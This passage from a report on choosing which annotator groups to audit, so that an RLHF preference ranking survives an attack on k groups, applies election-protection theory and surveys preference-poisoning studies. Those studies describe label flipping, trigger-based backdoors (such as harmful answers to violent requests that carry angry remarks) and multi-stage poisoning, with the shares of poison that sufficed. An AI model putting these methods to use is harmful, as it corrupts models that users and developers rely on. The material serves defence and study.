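# Choosing which annotator groups to audit so that a preference ranking survives an attack on k groups

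## How do annotators' labels become a ranking, and what would an audit protect?

A preference label records one person's judgment that one output of an AI system is better than another. Developers of language models collect many such labels and train on them to make the model produce more of what people chose and less of what they rejected. The labels often come in groups, because the people who write them (annotators) work for an outside vendor, at a particular site, or through a batch of accounts on a crowd-work platform. Someone who gains control of such a group can corrupt every label in it.

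Suppose a developer asks six vendors for 100 labels each on which of three responses, A, B or C, is best, and adds up the labels to rank the three. An attacker may control two of the vendors, but the developer doesn't know which, and has money to audit only a few. An "audit" here is an ideal check that guarantees the vendor's true labels are counted. The developer needs to know whether it can choose the audits in advance so that the ranking stays the same whichever two of the remaining vendors the attacker controls, and how hard it is to find such a choice with sixty vendors instead of six. Computer scientists who study elections have worked on almost the same problem, with polling stations in place of vendors. Whether their answers apply here depends on how the developer turns labels into a ranking.

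### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model on example answers until it can follow instructions. Second, annotators each see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these picks. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number as the response's score. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more responses like those that scored well.

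The fitting step relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a score, and the probability that an annotator prefers a response with score r to one with score s is

exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − r)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which comes to the same thing as charging each label a penalty of −log(probability) and minimising the total. A label that agrees with a lead of 2 costs about 0.13, while a label that contradicts it costs about 2.13, so false labels pull the two scores back together and, in sufficient number, past each other. (How few it takes in practice is the subject of the next section.)

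Christiano and colleagues brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their annotators watched pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. They noted that a gap in reward predicts a human choice much as a gap in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game.

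Direct preference optimisation, a method from May 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It uses the same labels, so a bad vendor is no less of a problem. Developers have also replaced some human feedback with judgments by other models. According to Lambert, academic work finds these synthetic preferences roughly as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

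### Nineteen votes, three winners

A reward model gives each response a single score for everybody. Fitting that score is ordinary estimation if annotators share the same preferences and differ only by mistake. If their preferences differ, fitting the score settles the disagreement and so acts as a voting rule, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for explicitly treating this as a social choice problem, because social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has long dealt with whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

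Three voting rules recur in the work on protecting elections. Suppose that nineteen annotators each rank the responses A, B and C:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 6 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Plurality counts only first places, so A wins with seven, against six each for B and C. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so C wins with 21 points to B's 20 and A's 16. Both are scoring rules, which award fixed points by position and add them up. Under the Condorcet rule, an option wins if it beats every other option head to head. Here B does, by ten votes to nine against both A and C. When no option beats all the others, every option wins under the version that Dey, Misra and colleagues (2019) use.

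The same nineteen people can therefore elect A, B or C, depending on how their votes are counted. Textbook RLHF would elect C. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate free score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly in Borda order. At the best fit, each response's predicted average chance of beating a random rival must equal its observed average. The observed average is its Borda score (up to scale), and the predicted average rises with its reward, so the two orders are the same. But many developers first reduce each pair to the response the majority preferred, discarding the size of the majority. The fitted reward then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win, and would put B first.

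An audit plan is therefore specific to one ranking rule. Votes that leave the plurality winner safe may still leave the Borda order vulnerable, as it is here, where C leads B by only one point.

Small differences in reward can have large effects after training. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of a response by exp(β × reward), up to a common factor, where β measures how hard the developer optimises. If two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.5, the higher-reward one ends up about 1.6 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 150 times as likely with β = 10. An attacker who reverses the order of two close responses may therefore gain far more than the narrow vote would suggest.

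For now, the ranking is the order that a voting rule produces from the annotators' labels. A real reward model has to generalise from a small sample of comparisons to prompts and responses that no annotator has seen, rather than keep a separate score for each response, so a guarantee about vote counts does not automatically apply to it.

### Why the group is the unit

Labels are bought under contract and delivered in batches. Lambert describes a typical order as lasting six weeks, with a new batch every week, and warns that buyers will probably discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. One large vendor, Mercor, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese digest of reporting by The Information and Wired. The digest also describes a supply-chain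 attack in March 2026 and notes that Meta had paused its work with Mercor over a security incident. No altered labels were reported, but Meta's pause applied to the whole vendor.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to corrupt labels, including signing up as an annotator on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, entering through an outsourcing firm, paying honest annotators to lie, and infecting their devices. The paper also explains that reading through the labels is a weak defence, because a preference has no correct answer to compare it with and a strange choice may be sincere. It limits how many individual labels the attacker can flip. A limit on how many groups the attacker can corrupt seems to better describe someone who bribes a site manager or breaks into a vendor's server, because one success gives them control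 of all the labels that pass through.

Annotator groups also produce bad labels without any attacker. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a data order worth five million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the work paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% was labelled carefully, and the other 95% was padding. Buyers have responded by auditing vendors. They test one supplier at a time to see whether its data improves the model, and permanently drop those that fail. In the case of this order, a buyer who inspected only the first 5% would have missed the padding.

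If two vendors quietly subcontract to the same firm, an attacker who compromises that firm reaches both, so a count of bad vendors understates the attack. The election models assume that groups do not overlap, so the developer has to define each group by who or what controls the labels, which may be a subcontractor or shared software rather than the vendor. The records needed to do this may be missing. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers collect preference data from groups of individuals and sometimes calibrate it labeller by labeller, but they do not always document or share how they made these decisions.

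### The audit game

Yue Yin, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Bo An and Noam Hazon introduced this model in a 2016 conference paper, *Optimally Protecting Elections*, and extended it in a 2018 journal article, *Optimal defense against election control by deleting voter groups*. They were thinking of bombed polling stations and hacked voting machines, and the protections they had in mind included auditing selected machines or districts.

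In the terms used here, there are n annotator groups. The defender commits to auditing at most b of them. The attacker sees the choice and then corrupts up to k of the others. In the original model corruption means deletion, so that every label in an attacked group disappears, and the defender recounts what is left. The defender wins if no attack changes the outcome. The defence problem asks whether a winning choice exists:

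is there a set D of at most b groups such that, for every set S of at most k groups outside D, the count without S gives the same outcome as the full count?

Yin and colleagues defined the outcome as the plurality winner, with ties going against the defender. Dey and colleagues extended the definition to every scoring rule and to the Condorcet rule, with the set of winners as the outcome. If the outcome is the whole order of the options, the question has the same form but is more demanding, because the defender must preserve the order of second and third place as well as that of first and second.

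The attacker and the defender both know how each group voted, and the attacker also knows which groups are safe. Yin and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much knowledge by arguing that serious attacks take preparation, and that an attacker can watch where past audits went or run the same published algorithm as the defender. Vendors would presumably also notice an audit. A guarantee that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against one who knows less.

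Back to the six vendors, with invented tallies:

| Vendor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 6 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 230 | 185 | 185 |

A leads each rival by 45 labels, and since B and C tie, only first place is at stake. With no audits, an attacker who deletes vendors 1 and 2 leaves B ahead of A by 155 to 145. Deleting vendors 3 and 4 does the same for C. Blocking both attacks takes at least two audits, and the choice of vendors matters. Auditing vendors 1 and 2 secures A against B but still lets the attacker delete 3 and 4. Auditing vendors 1 and 3 works, because no pair from the remaining four can bring A's lead over either rival below 25. All six vendors delivered the same number of labels, so a rule of auditing the largest would not have helped choose between them. The problem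 is awkward because each rival can overtake A through the deletion of different groups, and a single audit budget has to cover them all.

Deletion is also a milder attack than a labelling pipeline is likely to face, because a bad vendor is more likely to send false labels than none. If the attacker can rewrite a group's labels, protecting the tally above requires auditing all six vendors. Even vendor 5 could put B ahead by 250 to 200 by switching its 100 labels to B.

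Before 2016, the usual approach to protecting elections relied on attacks being hard to compute. Bartholdi and colleagues began this line of work in 1992, hoping that a hard enough computation would stop the attacker. Researchers called a voting rule "resistant" if working out the attack was intractable in the worst case, and "vulnerable" otherwise. Yin and colleagues objected that worst-case hardness is poor protection because people routinely solve large instances of supposedly intractable problems. Dey and colleagues add that under some rules the best attack is easy to compute anyway. The new model therefore gives the defender resources to use against the attack. For plurality with deleted groups, however, Yin and colleagues found that choosing the audits is itself computationally hard, although working out whether an attack succeeds is easy.

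### What "hard" means

In computer science, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Adding up labels and ranking the totals is well within P. Trying every possible audit set can take far longer, because the number of sets grows quickly. There are 15 ways to choose two of six vendors to audit, but about 75 billion ways to choose ten of sixty.

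NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, even if finding that evidence is slow. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku, which can take ages to solve but seconds to check. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into it, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still publicly unsettled in late November 2026, after 55 years. NP-completeness concerns the worst inputs, so the problem may still be easy for a developer's particular set of vendors.

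The second level of the polynomial hierarchy covers problems with one more layer, where we must decide whether some choice passes a quick check against every possible reply. In the defence problem, the choice is which groups to audit and the reply is the attack. An audit set alone is not enough to verify a "yes" quickly, because we must still rule out every attack on the other groups. If a fast method can do that, the problem is in NP. One example is plurality under deletion, for which Yin and colleagues proved the defence problem NP-complete.

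When the defender moves second, the extra layer can fall on the attacker's problem instead. In *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* (2019), the defender recounts districts after the attack. Without recounts, the attacker's problem is in NP, because one can guess a manipulation and check that it works. With recounts, the attacker needs a manipulation that survives every recount the defender is able to make.

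## How does poisoned human feedback enter a reward model, and how much does it take?

In the audit game, the attacker is given k groups to corrupt. An attacker targeting a real labelling pipeline would first have to gain access to the labels. They could do this in at least four places, some of which expose far more labels at once than others.

### Where an attacker can reach the labels

The smallest target is a single annotator, whom an attacker can bribe, hack or simply be. Even this can matter if few people do the labelling. Wu and colleagues point out that PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset with about 330,000 question-answer pairs, came from only 70 annotators. If they all did the same amount of work, four hostile annotators would control nearly 6% of it. (This is arithmetic. Wu and colleagues did not run the attack with annotators.)

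One person can use fake accounts to pose as many annotators. These accounts look independent to the developer, but they count as one group in an audit because the person who runs them can corrupt them all.

A labelling platform or vendor receives every label before the developer does, so someone who controls its database could rewrite the labels of honest annotators. None of the studies discussed here tests this or documents a case, but this entry point fits the audit game best because one intrusion compromises the whole group. The developer may also have little to check the delivered labels against. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) write in *PoisonBench* that model owners usually lack a full record of how their preference data was produced.

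Public datasets are the fourth route. HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, appears in four of the experiments below, and versions of PKU-SafeRLHF appear in three. Anyone who uses a poisoned copy of such a dataset imports all its bad labels at once. Unless the dataset records who labelled what, a developer can only treat it as one very large group.

Estimates of how easily an attacker could use any of these routes rest mostly on assumption. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which describes an attack on image generators, explicitly states that the attacker's access to the crowd workforce is a premise rather than a verifiable fact.

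The routes also differ in what the attacker can change. An annotator usually receives a fixed prompt with two fixed responses and can only lie about which is better. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider this the most realistic case, and it corresponds to our relabelling attack. Someone who edits a public dataset can also rewrite the prompts and responses. Several experiments below allow this, so their attackers are stronger than those in the voting models.

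### Two kinds of damage

Suppose annotators compare a refusal with a compliant answer on 10,000 dangerous requests, and prefer the refusal 9,000 times. An attacker flips 100 of those 9,000 labels, on the only 100 requests that contain a certain odd phrase. The refusal still wins by 8,900 to 1,100, so an audit plan meant to protect the ranking has succeeded. But on requests with the phrase, all the labels now favour compliance. A reward model that takes the prompt as input can learn this exception, and the language model trained on it may then refuse as usual unless a request contains the phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

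A guarantee about the overall ranking doesn't rule out a backdoor. To do that by counting votes, the developer would have to protect a separate ranking for the prompts that contain the trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. Most of the experiments that succeed with a small share of poison are backdoor attacks, so we should be careful about citing them as evidence that a few per cent of bad labels can overturn a ranking.

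### Making bad responses win

Some attacks do change which responses score higher in general. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make a model give longer answers, which would cost its users money, without making it noticeably less safe. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on PKU-SafeRLHF with 5% of the preference labels flipped. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one on 73% of test prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words).

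As a control, they flipped 5% at random among the pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter response. The resulting model gave longer answers on 57% of prompts and did more harm to safety, so choosing the labels carefully made a difference. Neither method worked at 1%, and careful selection needed about 3%.

The poisoned reward model preferred the longer response in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%, so at least 8% of the pairs changed order. Its accuracy at picking the safer response fell by only one percentage point, so a developer who monitored only the safety ranking would have seen little sign of the attack.

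Wu and colleagues achieved a larger reversal in 2024 with far fewer labels. They used a smaller version of the same dataset, with 30,000 pairs. They took the response that a clean reward model scored lowest, and after they flipped 0.3% of the labels, about 90, the poisoned reward model scored it above the alternatives every time. They also trained a language model with a poisoned reward model. With 1% of labels flipped, the language model chose a target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. They ran this language-model experiment only once because of its cost.

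Just 0.3% of the whole dataset can be a large share of the labels that bear on one response. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to repetition in the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and responses, many of them identical. The same kind of attack needed more labels in other settings. On Amazon product ratings it took 5% of labels to succeed every time, and in two of three simulated robot tasks even 10% succeeded only about half the time. The relevant margin for an audit plan is therefore the one for the responses under attack, which may rest on a few hundred labels in a dataset of many thousands.

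None of the existing defences tested, including discarding suspicious labels and adding noise during training, made a significant difference in the language-model setting. On the Amazon data with 10% of labels flipped, the best defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a target and 40% for demoting one.

### Getting the same effect with fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues asked in November 2025 how few label flips an attacker needs for a given effect. They start with a reward model that scores each response by a weighted sum of n fixed features, with the weights fitted to N comparisons. Each comparison gives a vector of differences between the two responses' features. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, the sum of these vectors weighted by the predicted probabilities equals their sum weighted by the labels. The fitted reward therefore depends on the N labels only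 through n totals, one per feature.

If N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels give the same totals and so the same reward model, and an attacker can look for the set with the fewest flips. The number of bad labels is therefore a poor measure of how far the reward model can move. Kusaka and colleagues suggest using their bounds to judge the risk of letting an untrusted person label k comparisons.

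They then applied the idea to the long-answer attack of Wang and colleagues, starting from a version that flipped 5% of labels. They tested it on Phi-3.5-mini and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which they trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). On PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 comparisons, the attack needed 8% to 13% fewer flips. On HH-RLHF, with about 161,000, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, so the share of flipped labels fell from 5% to between 3.5% and 4%. It needed no fewer flips on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 comparisons, about as many as the models had features.

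Using less poisoned data weakened the attack. On HH-RLHF, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer on average, and the smaller one made them 27% longer. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 108% and 87%. The drop is partly because DPO trains the whole model, whereas the theory holds the features fixed. Even so, if poisoning 5% was enough before, it would be unwise to treat 4% as safe.

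### Does a bigger dataset help?

The theory suggests that the number of bad labels an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset rather than staying fixed, so a developer should be able to dilute bad labels by buying more honest ones.

 

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika et al., 2025) studies attackers who add new comparisons to a dataset. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the number of comparisons the attacker must add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset. Doubling the honest data therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed, but this doesn't hinder an attacker who controls a fixed share of the dataset, because the number they contribute doubles too.

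Yang and colleagues themselves analysed flipped labels, for DPO with a simplified model that again uses a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular target model. At that target, the honest labels still pull the weights away with some total force g. Flipping one label changes the pull by a fixed vector, whatever the current weights, and the length of this vector is at most 2c, where c is a scaling constant that the developer sets. The flips have to cancel g, so the attacker needs at least

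‖g‖ / (2c)

of them, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With c = 0.1 and a pull of length 20, no attack with fewer than 100 flips can reach the target exactly. Since g adds up the pull of every label, it roughly doubles when the developer buys twice as many labels of the same kind, which fits the linear result for added comparisons.

The direction of the flips matters too. If each flip has length at most B and all of them push the same way, 100 flips can produce a push of 100B. If they push at right angles to one another, they produce only 10B. Yang and colleagues turn this into a certificate: no attack with K flips can bring training to within a tolerance ε of cancelling g if

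(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)),

where ‖g‖ is larger than ε and μ measures how closely the most similar pair of flips align, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. Repetitive data has a high μ and is easier to attack, in keeping with what Wu and colleagues saw. The certificate concerns one target model at a time, however, and the attacker may be happy with many others.

The experiments test the mathematics more than they measure the danger, because the researchers set them up so that a successful attack was sure to exist. They took small samples from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, chose some labels to flip, and calculated which target model those flips would produce. In a sample of 50 comparisons, their algorithms found all seven flips (14% of the labels), and the retrained model was about 19 times further from the clean model than from the target. For real data, deciding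 whether a successful set of flips exists at all is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP).

### Triggers need less

Backdoors require less poisoned feedback, because the honest labels hardly contradict them. In the first version of PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues tested 21 language models with DPO. For one set of attacks, they altered 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, adding a trigger phrase to the prompt and a mention of a brand or political subject to the preferred response. They then measured how much more often the trained model mentioned that brand or subject when the trigger was present.

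The same 3% had very different effects across models. Averaged over four subjects, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size does not explain the difference, since the rise was 67 points for Llama-2-7B and 12 for the larger Llama-2-13B. Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models mentioned the subjects about as often as clean ones did. Fu and colleagues also report that the effect has a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO.

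Ordinary users are unlikely to type a fixed trigger phrase. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead targeted users who add an angry remark to a violent request. They wanted a model to give these users harmful answers and to behave normally otherwise. They used the HH-RLHF dataset and poisoned both the example answers and the preference data for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B.

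With 1% poison, Llama-3.2-1B answered harmfully on 60% of violent prompts with angry remarks from training, and on 56% with angry remarks it had not seen. A backdoor triggered by a single rare word reached 56% with its own trigger but only 34% with the unseen remarks. With 10% poison, the angry-remark attack reached 80% with remarks from training and 76% with unseen ones. On other prompts, the model answered harmfully about 20% of the time at both poison levels. The published comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so we can't tell how much of that 20% the poison caused. The gap between targeted and other prompts is still large, and a single ranking over all prompts would hide it by averaging them together.

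### Poison in more than one stage

Developers also buy example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the first step of training, and these may come from a different supplier than the preference labels. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both kinds of data for Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, to make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared.

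They first poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) among the example answers, which produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. They then trained the model on clean preference data, using either DPO or a separate reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both methods brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, so it appeared to be gone, judging by the model's behaviour.

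In tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, the effect of poisoning only the preference data depended on the training method. With DPO, the backdoor worked every time once 2% of the preference pairs were poisoned, but with a reward model and PPO, even 5% had no meaningful effect.

Combining the attacks was much more effective. With 0.5% of the refusals already poisoned, poisoning about 1% of the preference pairs was enough for DPO to produce a backdoor that worked nearly every time. With 2% of the refusals poisoned, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data, which had failed on its own, restored the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion" because each attack looks harmless when the stages are tested separately.

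So the share of bad preference labels a developer can tolerate depends partly on data outside the audit plan. Fully clean preference data suppressed the backdoor in these experiments. But the audit game allows up to k groups to stay corrupt as long as the ranking survives, and the few per cent of labels they supply may be enough for a hidden backdoor to work.

### Nobody corrupted a whole group

None of the studies discussed here tests the audit game's attack, in which some annotator groups are entirely corrupt and the rest are honest.

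| Study | Share changed | Where the poison went | Effect sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% in the main test | chosen across the dataset | longer answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% to 10% | chosen across the dataset | one response promoted or demoted |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% or 5% | spread at random | triggered |
| Kusaka and colleagues | about 3.5% to 4.6% | chosen across the dataset | longer answers |
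| Dutta and colleagues | 1% or 10% | random violent prompts | triggered by angry remarks |
| Yang and colleagues | 7 of 50, 10 of 401 | anywhere in a small sample | a chosen target model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | up to 5% of preference pairs | spread at random | triggered |

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing a corrupt group when they let the attacker see and change only part of the data. In simulated robot and Atari tasks, the attack's success rate fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. But the part did not correspond to particular annotators, and Wu and colleagues did not report the test for language models.

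The experiments with randomly placed bad labels are informative about groups to some extent, because the usual training loss adds up a penalty for each label and ignores who supplied it. If a developer assigns comparisons to vendors at random, bad labels from one vendor should therefore affect the reward model much like the same number of bad labels scattered over the dataset.

A corrupt vendor can pick the most damaging comparisons only from its own batch, while the attackers in the table could pick from the whole dataset. But the vendor can corrupt far more comparisons. One of six equal vendors holds 17% of the labels, more than almost any of these experiments changed, and two hold a third. With sixty equal vendors, two would hold 3.3%, which is within the range where attacks have worked.

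Vendors also don't always receive random comparisons. If one vendor labels all the medical questions, whoever controls it can reverse every medical label while holding only a small share of the total. The flips would probably resemble one another, and Yang and colleagues' certificate is weakest when they do. A developer should probably check whether the ranking survives an attack for medical questions as well as overall.

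Wu and colleagues propose a remedy in which many people label each comparison and the developer takes the majority view. This helps against scattered dishonest annotators, but not against a corrupt vendor that employs everyone labeling a given comparison, so the developer would need to spread each comparison over several groups.

### How much training still depends on human preferences

Poisoned human feedback matters only to the extent that developers still train on human preference labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for correcting harmful or biased behaviour that a model learns from its original training text. For image generators, *The Alignment Illusion* surveyed 14 popular models released since mid-2023 and concluded that RLHF had become standard, although it could not establish whether four of them used it. Neither source gives the share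 of labels that came from people.

One of the two main substitutes for human feedback is AI feedback, where another model makes the comparisons, though Lambert notes that leading laboratories still prize their human data. AI feedback removes annotators as an entry point, but if one model supplies all the labels, it is in effect a single group, and an attacker who compromises it controls all of them.

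The other substitute is a verifiable reward, where a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests, so there is no preference label to flip. Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, out of their experiments because they say it resists preference poisoning under their assumptions. Yet *The Alignment Illusion* lists GRPO as one of the routes by which poisoned preferences reach an image generator. Both claims can hold, because GRPO can learn from a program's checks or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

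Human preferences are hardest to replace on questions no program can check, such as whether a refusal was warranted or an explanation was clear. None of these sources measures how much of a leading model's training in 2026 involves such questions.

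## When does a chosen set of audits guarantee the ranking?

If ten of sixty vendors are audited, an attacker who can corrupt five of the other fifty has about two million sets to choose from. A developer doesn't need to try them all if each group's points add up to the total, because sorting is enough to find the worst attack on behalf of any given rival.

### The most that one group can do

Let w be the option that wins the full count and c any rival. Write s_i(w) for the points that w gets from group i. The margin of w over c is

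M(c) = the sum, over all groups, of s_i(w) − s_i(c).

If the attacker deletes group i, w loses whatever lead it had there, so the damage is

s_i(w) − s_i(c).

An attacker who relabels the group can rewrite every label to put c first and w last. Suppose the group has n_i labels and a first place is worth h points more than a last place (h is 1 for plurality and 2 for Borda with three options). The lead of w in that group then falls to −n_i × h, so the damage is

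s_i(w) − s_i(c) + n_i × h.

The extra term can change which groups are dangerous. Suppose one vendor's 100 labels split evenly between w and c, while all 40 labels from a smaller vendor favour w. Under plurality, deleting the large vendor's labels leaves w's margin over c unchanged, while deleting the small vendor's labels reduces it by 40 points. But changing all of a vendor's labels to c reduces the margin by 100 points for the large vendor and 80 for the small one.

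A set of audits protects w exactly when, for every rival c,

the k largest damages among the unaudited groups add up to less than M(c).

The proof adapts an argument by Yin and colleagues. For any rival c, corrupting a set of groups reduces w's lead over c by at most the sum of their damages, and the attacker can achieve that sum. The attacker can therefore reduce the lead most by corrupting the k unaudited groups with the largest damages. If their total is below M(c), w stays ahead of c under every attack. Otherwise, corrupting those groups lets c tie or overtake w. The attack succeeds if any rival catches w, even if a third option ends up winning, so the developer has to check every rival.

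Yin and colleagues prove this for plurality, with deletion and no audits. Audits only remove groups from the list to be sorted. For relabelling, Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* covers single votes under any scoring rule. Xia's algorithm sorts the votes by the winner's points minus the rival's and changes the top k to put the rival first and the winner last. Single votes are all the same size, so the term n_i × h doesn't affect their order. The version for groups of different sizes is a small derivation from these two results, not a published theorem.

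The attacker may corrupt fewer than k groups, so a negative damage should count as zero. Suppose w leads by 5 in an audited group and by 60 in one unaudited group, and trails by 10 in another unaudited group. An attacker with k = 2 succeeds by deleting only the group where w leads by 60, but would fail by deleting both unaudited groups. The guarantee also depends on how ties are treated. Yin and colleagues and Dey and colleagues both count a new tie as a failure. In *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery*, Chen, Sunny and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who rewrites individual voters' votes and must push a rival strictly ahead. Under their convention, the guarantee still holds if the sum equals M(c).

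A computer can run the test quickly even for thousands of groups because it needs only one sort per rival. Finding a set of audits that passes is much harder. The sorting method requires that points add up group by group. They do not under Copeland's rule, and Xia proves that even deciding whether k changed votes can alter the winner is NP-complete.

A 2004 race for the Utah legislature illustrates the calculation. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (Dopp, 2009) gives the precinct counts. The winner had 9,614 of 13,495 ballots and the runner-up 2,930, a margin of 6,684. If an attacker could rewrite whole precincts, changing the five most damaging would cut the margin by 6,232 votes, and adding a sixth would cut it by 7,359, enough to reverse the result. So even without any audits, the result was safe against an attack on any five of the 23 precincts, but not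 against an attack on those six, which held 37% of the ballots.

### Six groups, worked through

Suppose six annotator groups supply 100 labels each, and each label records an annotator's choice of the best of A, B and C. The attacker can corrupt two groups. The tallies are invented. The last four columns show the damage to A's lead over each rival.

| Group | A | B | C | Deletion, vs B | Deletion, vs C | Relabelling, vs B | Relabelling, vs C |
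|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 170 | 170 |
| G2 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 75 | 165 | 175 |
| G3 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 55 | 125 | 155 |
| G4 | 60 | 5 | 35 | 55 | 25 | 155 | 125 |
| G5 | 45 | 50 | 5 | −5 | 40 | 95 | 140 |
| G6 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | −5 | 140 | 95 |
| Total | 370 | 120 | 110 | 250 | 260 | | |

A leads B by 250 and C by 260. A needs no audits against deletion, because the two largest damages total 70 + 65 = 135 for B and 75 + 70 = 145 for C, both well below the corresponding leads.

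Under relabelling, by contrast, either rival can win if no groups are audited, because the two largest damages add up to 170 + 165 = 335 for B and 175 + 170 = 345 for C. Auditing G1, G2, G3 and G4 leaves only G5 and G6 open to attack. Their damages add up to 95 + 140 = 235 for B, which is below 250, and 140 + 95 = 235 for C, which is below 260, so A is safe by at least 15 labels.

No other set of four audits works. Each leaves a different pair of groups open to attack, and each of those pairs lets a rival catch A:

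| Unaudited pair | Damage vs B (safe below 250) | Damage vs C (safe below 260) |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 | 335 | 345 |
| G1, G3 | 295 | 325 |
| G1, G4 | 325 | 295 |
| G1, G5 | 265 | 310 |
| G1, G6 | 310 | 265 |
| G2, G3 | 290 | 330 |
| G2, G4 | 320 | 300 |
| G2, G5 | 260 | 315 |
| G2, G6 | 305 | 270 |
| G3, G4 | 280 | 280 |
| G3, G5 | 220 | 295 |
| G3, G6 | 265 | 250 |
| G4, G5 | 250 | 265 |
| G4, G6 | 295 | 220 |
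| G5, G6 | 235 | 235 |

Three audits can't work either, because they leave three groups open, and at least two of the three pairs among them would be unsafe.

The pair G3 and G5 shows why the developer has to check each rival separately. An attack on these two groups cannot let B catch A, since the damage is only 220. But if the attacker rewrites both groups to favour C, C wins by 300 to 265.

The damages assume that the attacker can rewrite every label in a group. Dopp scales them down by an assumed fraction, reasoning that a precinct in which every opposing vote vanished would look suspicious. *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* similarly allows each district its own cap on the number of votes the attacker can change. If no more than 20 labels per group could change unnoticed in our example, A could lose at most 40 points in one group and 80 in two, so it would need no audits.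 The guarantee would then depend on the check that is supposed to catch larger changes, and such a check is hard to trust when sincere annotators disagree.

Many preference labels compare just two responses. If an option's score is the number of comparisons it wins, the worst a group can do is make w lose every comparison it appears in and c win every comparison it appears in. In the formula, only n_i × h changes, becoming the number of comparisons in the group that include c.

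### From the winner to the whole order

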